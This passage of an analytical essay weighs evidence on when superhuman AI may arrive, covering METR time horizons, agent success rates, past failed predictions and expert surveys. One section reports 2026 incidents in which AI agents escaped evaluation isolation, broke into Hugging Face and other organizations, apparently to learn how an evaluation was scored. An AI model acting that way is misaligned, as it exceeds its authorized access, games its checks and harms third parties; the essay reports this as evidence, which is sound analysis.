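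| Doubling time | Months from a 5-hour start | Months from a 12-hour start | Months from a 66-hour start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| 4 months | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 196 days | 33 | 24 | 9 |

Starting from a 12-hour horizon, a model would reach the working month in January 2027, May 2027 or February 2028. All three dates are based on the assumptions that the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate through lengths that METR could not measure reliably when it started, and that every doubling is about equally hard.

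The second assumption is doubtful. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The leading models made most of that easier gain between GPT-4 and o1, so a doubling time calculated from 2024 onward probably overstates how fast the horizon grows later.

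Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Witkin had complained in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human testers were a very small and biased sample. That matters most if stronger testers took the harder tasks, because the doubling time could then be wrong too. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

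A model that reached 167 hours could still not replace an employee for a month. METR likens its tasks to work that a new hire or outside contractor could do without knowing the project. The tasks come from a few technical fields and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR also compares models with competent professionals, while superhuman AI would have to beat the best ones.

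### Why half the time is not reliable

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised the care that went into METR's tasks. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, however, he criticized METR for rating an AI by how long humans take to solve problems that the AI gets right half the time, a success rate few people would accept from an accountant.

On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. An employer could rely on GPT-5 for the first group if they knew in advance which tasks were in it, but would otherwise have to check everything.

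METR's curve gives an idea of how much shorter tasks must be for a model to complete them more reliably. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. If its 50% horizon was 16 hours, b in the formula is 1, and the model would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 1 hour 47 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes. The 99% figure is only an extrapolation, because METR has not measured a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks.

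Marcus is right that the usual graph makes AI look more dependable than it is. His objection has less force against the trend, because METR finds that 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates. If both keep doubling every four months, an 80% horizon that is now a quarter of the 50% horizon will reach today's 50% level in eight months. The 99% horizon would reach that level in a little over two years if it grew as fast, but nobody has shown that it does.

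Some newer tests measure consistency directly. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, answered 62.5% of the questions on a financial-analysis benchmark correctly on all five attempts (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026)). A model with a 91% chance of getting each question right, independently on each attempt, would get about the same score.

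### Real work inside the companies

OpenAI has also published estimates, in *Research acceleration* (2026), of how often its agents, models that can use a computer to carry out a task, finish research jobs set by its staff. The estimated success rate on jobs that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On jobs of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

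Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used such data to find the length of job that agents complete 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times longer. A gap of perhaps as much as tenfold was expected, because specialists who know the field work faster than METR's testers. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% figure rose much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

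These figures are a strong reason not to read benchmark horizons as forecasts of what AI will do in a job. They also depend heavily on the success rate used as the threshold. In October OpenAI's agents succeeded nearly half the time on jobs of two to four hours, roughly ten times as long as the jobs they completed 80% of the time. They must therefore fail fairly often on short jobs too, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with length. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reported OpenAI's warning that its staff may have given agents different jobs as the models improved, which makes comparisons over time less reliable. If the newer jobs were harder, the success rates understate the improvement.

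METR has started testing work that calls for judgment. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

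AI that helps build better AI could bring superhuman AI closer, which bears on the objection that it is too distant. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and said people still led the work. It gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees said AI made them about 12 times as productive.

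METR acknowledged in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that the measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who said the report "is missing too much". The finding is reasonable evidence that AI is helping Anthropic's researchers, but it gives little indication of whether the help will compound.

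### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI models score well on written biology tests, and some advocates fear that they could turn beginners into capable laboratory workers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, randomly assigned to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The main outcome was whether they completed a core series of laboratory tasks. In the AI group 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

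That is about four people against five. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was significant either. In a combined analysis, the AI group's estimated chance of success on a typical task was 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI somewhat lowering the chance of success, having no effect or more than doubling it.

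The trial is still better evidence about practical work than any written test, and skeptics can cite it as a good example of high scores that did not produce a clear benefit. It tested how much mid-2025 models helped beginners with physical work, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. It also did not test whether AI could outperform experts at the intellectual part of biology.

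### Agents that went beyond their authorized scope

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR counted about 700 agents that took part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations. Both developers paused some of their work in the following months.

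These incidents provide a kind of evidence that test scores can't, because the targets were real organizations and nobody had set up the break-ins as exercises with a known solution. The agents in July also exchanged messages and worked together, whereas METR's original tasks, as Witkin points out, leave out interaction with other agents. Anyone who thinks that AI agents can do nothing outside a benchmark has to explain how they managed this.

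The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender argue in *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (2026) that the hacking incidents were really security failures, and that talk of runaway models lets companies blame their products. They have a good point about responsibility, since companies chose to build and run the agents. But weak security is common, and exploiting it takes real capability, even if a better-run company would have stopped the attack.

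The incidents don't necessarily show superhuman ability, since people also break into companies. We can't tell from the incidents how often agents tried and failed, or how well expert humans would have done against the same targets. They are also weak evidence that the agents wanted power. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation was scored.

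## The record of past predictions and warnings

People have extrapolated from promising AI results since the 1950s, and the first extrapolations were badly wrong. A skeptic shown a chart of rising time horizons can therefore reply that enthusiasts have always said superhuman AI was close and have always been mistaken. This is partly true, but skeptics have also made wrong predictions, and a missed date proves less than people on either side tend to assume.

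### What the founders promised

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, predicted that ten people working together could make a significant advance in one summer. In November 1957 Herbert Simon, who had attended the workshop, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would prove an important new theorem. Beating the champion took until 1997, forty years instead of ten. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which they still can't do sixty years later.

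In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. The quotation appeared in *Life* magazine, and Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. But Minsky had written in a 1967 book that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation", so any misquotation exaggerated a view he did hold.

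Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI research. His 1973 report found that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He put much of the blame on combinatorial explosion. A program with ten options at each step faces 100,000 possible sequences after five steps and a hundred billion billion after twenty, so a method that solves a toy problem can be useless on a real one. The British government soon stopped funding AI research at most universities. In the United States, the defense research agency DARPA also cut back, partly out of disappointment and partly because Congress wanted it to pay for work with a direct military use.

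Lighthill's report helps a skeptic more than Simon's missed dates do, because it explains why the predictions failed, and anyone can ask whether that explanation applies to a later system. The explanation fit programs that searched through possibilities by rule well, but it applies less well to networks that learn from examples which possibilities are worth considering.

These promises also came from a few famous people. A survey by the British researcher Donald Michie in the early 1970s suggests that most computer scientists at the time thought human-level AI was more than 40 years away. The claim that researchers have always said it was near is truer of the ones journalists quoted than of the field as a whole.

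### Ninety-five dated predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looked at the record systematically. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 to one year. He took the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance if the predictor gave one.

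Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that they expect AI just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support this, because only 12 of the 55 predictors whose lifespan could be estimated put AI within five years of their own expected death. The second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, had more support, since 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. That share was 34% among predictions labeled as expert and 39% among the rest, and 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern, so Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing.

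That conclusion came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column saying who was an expert. The study had used a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the entries. It therefore counted an AI researcher who gave reasons for a date as a "non-expert", but could count an outsider who relied on experts as an expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

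Armstrong then sorted the predictors by what they actually worked on:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, and researchers who work on AGI itself are the most optimistic. AI Impacts (2015), the research group where Grace worked, had cleaned the same data and found a similar gap. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though the comparison includes only 13 people in the first group and 16 in the second. People who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it, so the gap doesn't show that working on it makes anyone a better judge. AI Impacts also found that public predictions tended to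 be about a decade earlier than those similar people gave in surveys, so an audience that hears only public predictions will get too optimistic an impression.

The tendency to say "about twenty years" survived the correction in every group except the one labeled "Others". That is a good reason to distrust a round number offered without an argument. But only 15 of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012, so the data do not show that everyone was wrong. The median date in the original data was 2030, so about half of the predictions cannot have failed yet. Until human-level AI exists, every prediction of it is either wrong or still open, so the record would contain no successes even on the day before it arrived.

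### Confident predictions of failure

Advocates often cite Ernest Rutherford in response to Simon. In September 1933 Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech the next day and, while walking in London, thought of a nuclear chain reaction driven by neutrons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell retells the story in *Human Compatible* (2019) to warn against betting that human ingenuity will fail.

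Szilard had only an idea that day. He did not know which element would sustain the reaction, other scientists discovered the fission of uranium only in late 1938, and the first reactor ran in 1942. Nine years is still very quick for something Rutherford had called moonshine. The more serious objection is that Russell chose the case because Rutherford was wrong. A skeptic can find an opposite case in fusion power. Donovan (2025), a longtime supporter of fusion, writes in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* that he hears in the talk of superintelligence the same assurances that utopia is one round of investment away. Rutherford's case shows that an eminent expert can dismiss something shortly before it becomes possible. To learn how often that happens, we would also have to count the dismissals that turned out to be right, and there are surely a great many.

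AI skeptics have also made predictions that soon looked wrong. In a January 2022 podcast, Yann LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were answering that question correctly. His example was public by then and may have been in their training data, but they also handled variations. In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would reliably earn A's on his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A on one within three months. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews his January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer he thought the prediction had failed, but when he checked, he found the case more ambiguous.

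Recent optimists have done no better. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. It also marks two other predictions as false: one forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and a programmer offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own system would reach AGI. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%. Redwood works on the dangers of advanced AI, so doubts about early dates don't come only from skeptics.

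### A skeptic's scorecard

Brooks, who helped found the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has made his predictions easier to check than most in this debate. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. For each event he gave a year before which it would not happen, a year by which it would, or the label "not in my lifetime". In Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he concludes that the predictions held up well but were a little too optimistic overall. He recalls that many readers in 2018 thought them very pessimistic.

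His predictions about robots have held up for eight years. He said that robots able to carry a package from a van into a house would not be in use before 2028, and by mid-2026 he had not seen even a plausible demonstration. He gave the same year for robots that help old people with several physical tasks, and now thinks they will take much longer.

His record on language models is harder to judge. He predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from research already published. He counts language models as fulfilling that prediction, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. But language models are deep learning, so a stricter judge might not count it as correct. He was stricter about his prediction that a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context would be in use by 2025. In January he wrote that he had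 been too optimistic, because the models still lacked a proper memory.

Brooks grades his own predictions, and some of his rules favor him. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* describes a category called "hemming and hawing" for products that seem to exist but aren't what their makers promised. He puts Waymo's driverless taxis there because remote staff help them when they get stuck. That is reasonable, but it lets him claim accuracy when others might mark him wrong. However, he has never altered the original text, and he relaxed his definition of a driverless taxi for one later prediction, which made it easier to prove him wrong.

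A "no earlier than" prediction is also easier to get right, because it comes true if nothing happens. Brooks acknowledges this about his dates for people on Mars, which he now thinks were wildly optimistic but expects to mark as "not wrong". Most of his predictions concern machines that move through the physical world, and none gives a date for AI that outperforms people at intellectual work. Such a system could still fail his test for a robot as attentive and faithful as a dog, which he dates no earlier than 2048. His scorecard is good evidence that deployment is slower than demonstrations suggest, but weak evidence about superhuman AI.

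### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. It released only a much smaller version, saying that people might use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. Headlines called the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two graduate students had built a copy. GPT-2 now looks weak, and critics often cite the episode when a company says that a new model is dangerous.

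OpenAI had been more careful than the headlines. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. The warning was also about spam and propaganda, so it bears on claims about superhuman AI only as evidence of how OpenAI judges danger. The critics have a point there, because OpenAI thought a model might do serious harm and nobody has shown that it did any. Wider fears of AI propaganda have fared poorly too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists a rise in AI propaganda among the things that an otherwise successful 2021 forecast got wrong.

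A sensible policy can produce false alarms. Suppose a developer delays a model whenever it sees a 10% chance of serious misuse. About nine in ten of its delays will be unnecessary, but the policy is worthwhile if the misuse would do more than ten times as much harm as a delay. One release without incident is therefore not enough to judge the policy. Each unnecessary delay also makes the public less likely to listen next time, and a developer should count that among the harms of delaying. The developers who paused their work after the break-ins of July 2026, by contrast, were reacting to something their models had already done.

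### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might develop from 2025 on. In the scenario, AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and wrote the 2021 forecast that got propaganda wrong. Astral Codex Ten, whose author also worked on the scenario, describes that forecast as right about almost everything. Its misses include two events that happened well before Kokotajlo expected, the US restricting chip exports to China and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy.

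In February 2026 two of the scenario's authors, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo, published a grade. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The individual results varied a lot:

- The authors had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain, although the faulty checks in that test may have held scores down.
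- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' forecasting model but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

A strict grader would judge the authors by the graph. Elsewhere, they graded themselves more strictly than they had to. Weighting all 15 measurable predictions equally would have given 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category and reported the lower figure.

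The grade improved over the year. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and used 75% as a working figure. They had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which they had done badly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had been mostly on pace. It is hard to tell how this affected the grade without recalculating from their spreadsheet. They admitted that China had not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described, and said their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, which had not grown at all in the survey they used.

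The scenario runs for 33 months from its publication in April 2025. At 65% of the pace, it would take about 51 months and end in mid-2029, and at 75% it would take 44 months and end in late 2028. Even at 65%, the forecast would be about a year and a half too early, compared with 30 years for Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion. But these grades measure revenue, computing power and benchmark scores, which come before the disputed part of the scenario. A forecaster could be right about all three and still be wrong that automated research leads to superintelligence within a year.

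AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. They lengthened during 2025, and then the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much closer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They reasoned that if METR was right about Anthropic, AI was already speeding up research by an amount the scenario had placed five months later. All of them now expect AI that replaces the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work. They published quickly, warned of possible modeling errors, and relied on the heavily redacted report for evidence. It is reasonable to revise a forecast, but a team that changes its view this much in three months should expect listeners to allow for another change in the next three.

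The title of AI 2027 also caused trouble. In late 2025 its authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were later. A forecaster's most likely year and median can be far apart. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance and every later year a little less, 2027 is the most likely year, but the forecaster still thinks there is an 85% chance that the event won't happen that year. Its failure to happen in 2027 would not refute the forecast. Readers who took the title as a deadline will think the forecast was wrong, and the authors are partly to blame for that.

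### What a missed date changes

The villagers learn a lot about the shepherd boy from his false alarms, but very little about wolves. To see why, suppose listeners put the chance of some disaster at 10% based on other evidence, and think a forecaster is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful forecaster warns 80% of the time when a disaster is coming and 20% of the time when it isn't. A careless one always warns. The forecaster's first warning raises the listeners' estimate from 10% to about 14%.

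Now suppose that the forecaster has already given two false alarms about other matters. Careless forecasters give false alarms far more often than careful ones, so the listeners' confidence that this one is careful falls from 50% to about 4%. A new warning then raises their estimate of the probability of disaster from 10% to only 10.2%, which is about four percentage points lower than if their confidence had stayed at 50%. Distrust of the forecaster can't push the estimate below the 10% that the other evidence supports, because a worthless warning isn't evidence against the disaster.

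False alarms about the same event are slightly more informative, because each date that passes without the event is ruled out. Suppose someone in 1965 gave human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 1985, 30% between then and 2025, 20% between 2025 and 2045, and 20% later or never. Once 2025 passed without it, the last two possibilities would be equally likely, so the chance of its arriving between 2025 and 2045 would have risen from 20% to 50%. The failed predictions count against the early dates, but they do not favor "never" over "soon" unless they also reveal something new about the difficulty of the problem, as they did with combinatorial explosion.

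The more confident a prediction was, the more its failure should reduce trust in the person who made it. Simon predicted outright that a computer would be champion, and it wasn't. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, said there was a "reasonable chance" of a world in which a disaster kills very large numbers of people within six months, as Mother Jones reported. If he meant 10%, he thought a quiet May nine times as likely as a disaster, so a quiet May should hardly affect his reputation. But no single outcome could count much against him, so such estimates can be checked only over a long series, by seeing whether events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

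The blogger thezvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that past predictive failures are unimportant and that what matters is what happens next. Past failures don't affect what will happen, but they do matter in deciding whom to believe. Anyone who can examine the evidence directly has little need of the forecaster's record. Most people can't, especially when a company has redacted the evidence, so the record is much of what they have to judge by.

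### Choosing what to compare it with

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy treat the appeal to past failures as a type of mistaken thinking, arguing that history cannot predict something as unpredictable as AI. Yet they also appeal to history, though to a different part of it, when they argue that many of today's AI systems would have seemed impossible a generation ago.

| Reference class | Result | Weakness |
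|---|---|---|
| Famous predictions of human-level AI before 1980 | All too early | A few prominent people, reasoning about very different programs |
| Promises of fusion power | Still no commercial power plant | Fusion has a clearly defined goal, as Donovan points out, and superintelligence does not |
| Dismissals like Rutherford's | Wrong within a decade | People remember them because they were wrong |
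| Forecasts of AI results a year ahead | Too high for 2025, some too low for 2026 | Short-range, and about tests |

The last row includes the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress*, who as a group overshot.

People who agree on the history can still get very different estimates of the chance of superhuman AI by dividing that history up differently. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts, after n failures in a row, as m / (n + m + 1). It assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and that at the outset all values of that chance are equally likely. If each year since 1956 counts as an attempt, there have been 70 failures, and the chance of success in the next 20 years is 20/91, or 22%. If the attempts are instead equal amounts of research effort, and the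 next 20 years bring three times as much effort as all the years so far, the chance is about 75%. Neither figure is a serious forecast, and someone who thinks that superhuman AI may be impossible would lower both.

Armstrong and Sotala suggest a better way to choose, which the spreadsheet error doesn't affect. They distinguish goals that need a lot of known work, which they call grind, from goals that need new insights. People predict grind fairly well. Video games are often late but usually appear within a reasonable time of their announced dates, and computer chips improved steadily for decades. Insights are harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster who extrapolates from computing power or time horizons treats superhuman AI as grind, and first has to show that it needs no new insights.

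Simon never showed that, and chess turned out to need far more computing power than he had. Today's advocates have measured trends, which he lacked, and those trends can be checked every few months. Newport's claim that superhuman AI is many innovations away implies that the trends will stop short of it. If he is right, the comparison with the 1950s is fair and nobody can give a reliable date, early or late. If the remaining work is mostly hard but routine, AI 2027 is like a video game schedule that slips, and progress at 65 or 75% of the predicted pace makes it a fairly good forecast.

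## What surveys and forecasting tournaments show

Someone who can't judge whether superhuman AI still needs new insights might reasonably ask the people who work on AI. Advocates and skeptics have both done this and reported that the experts agree with them, sometimes based on the same answers.

### A panel in 2009 and a single question in 2016

In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, reviewed fears that people could lose control of intelligent machines. The panel's conclusion, which Yampolskiy quotes, was skeptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control, and it attributed the more radical views to "futurists and science-fiction authors". This is decent evidence of what established researchers thought at the time. But a panel's organizers choose its members, and the conclusion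 gave no probabilities, so we can't tell whether the members thought the chance of an explosion was one in ten or one in a million. Yampolskiy's evidence on the other side is no better, because he infers a broad consensus on AI risk from open letters that thousands of practitioners signed, and such letters don't show how many people declined to sign.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried counting. In March 2016 the AAAI sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers with long and significant records in the field. It quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the 80 replies as percentages, which convert to these numbers of people:

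| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* as proof that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, where they pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell was one of the 54 fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was very worried. They also noted that the same figures would support a headline saying that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

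Neither headline follows from the answers. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2050 and dreaded it would have ticked the same box as one who expected it in 2500 and looked forward to it. Someone can also expect an event without thinking it inevitable, and the form had no option for respondents who were unsure. The survey shows that in 2016 three quarters of the fellows who replied expected superintelligence at some point, and that very few expected it soon. It therefore gave some support to the view that superhuman AI was distant, but none to the claim that experts considered it impossible.

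Dafoe and Russell took their own figures from a survey that Bostrom helped run in 2012 and 2013, whose recipients included the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. The 15% covers both outcomes that are bad on balance and existential catastrophe. According to the invitation, which Bostrom and Müller reprint in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", but only 29 of the 100 replied.

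### How AI Impacts surveys researchers

AI Impacts has since run much larger surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe how they carried out the third:

1. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals, and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them.
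2. They sent an invitation that described the subject only vaguely, and offered $50 for taking part.
3. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.
4. They gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question, in order to measure framing effects, which are changes in people's answers caused by the wording or format of a question.

Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. Newspapers quote the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, which is not the same as the year by which half of the researchers expect the event. If three people put the chance by some year at 90%, 30% and 30%, the average is 50%, but only one of them thinks the event is more likely than not to have happened by then.

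### Every task in 2047, every occupation in 2116

The survey's main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is stricter than superhuman AI because it includes physical work and cost. The 2023 respondents gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A smaller group, asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, gave a 50% chance by 2116.

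An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the date for occupations is 69 years later than the date for tasks. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have been predicting when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

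The format of the question also affected the forecasts. People who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

| Answers collected | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
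| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The last row comes from a wave that AI Impacts published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, got a 10% response and analyzed answers from 1,580 people after removing those it had invited by mistake. The answers were 21 months old when published, so the respondents had not seen any model released in 2025 or 2026. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues it draws names from.

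Both dates have moved closer since 2022, which counts against the claim that experts keep pushing superhuman AI into the future. But the first moved 13 years in little more than one year, after the release of ChatGPT, so it isn't a stable measurement. In the journal version of the paper, however, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 narrower tasks with the 2016 answers and find that the expected dates for 15 of them had moved later.

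Some of the estimates already look too late. In 2023 the respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within 22 years. By the summer of 2026 it was debatable whether an AI had got a paper into one.

### Five percent and sixteen percent

The most quoted result of the 2023 survey is the probability respondents gave that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. For example, five answers of 0, 1, 5, 20 and 55% would give those figures. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers, so the median is closer to the typical answer, while the mean better reflects how worried the most worried people are.

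Small changes in the question produced inconsistent answers. One group estimated the chance that an inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. That can't be more probable than AI causing the outcome in any way at all, but the median rose to 10% and the mean to 19.4%. All respondents also had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divide 100% among its possible long-run effects. This assumption should have raised the estimates of disaster or left them unchanged, but the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was only 9%.

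Grace and colleagues report an extreme example from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may give steadier estimates. Their 5% shows that many of them don't regard the danger as negligible, but it shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

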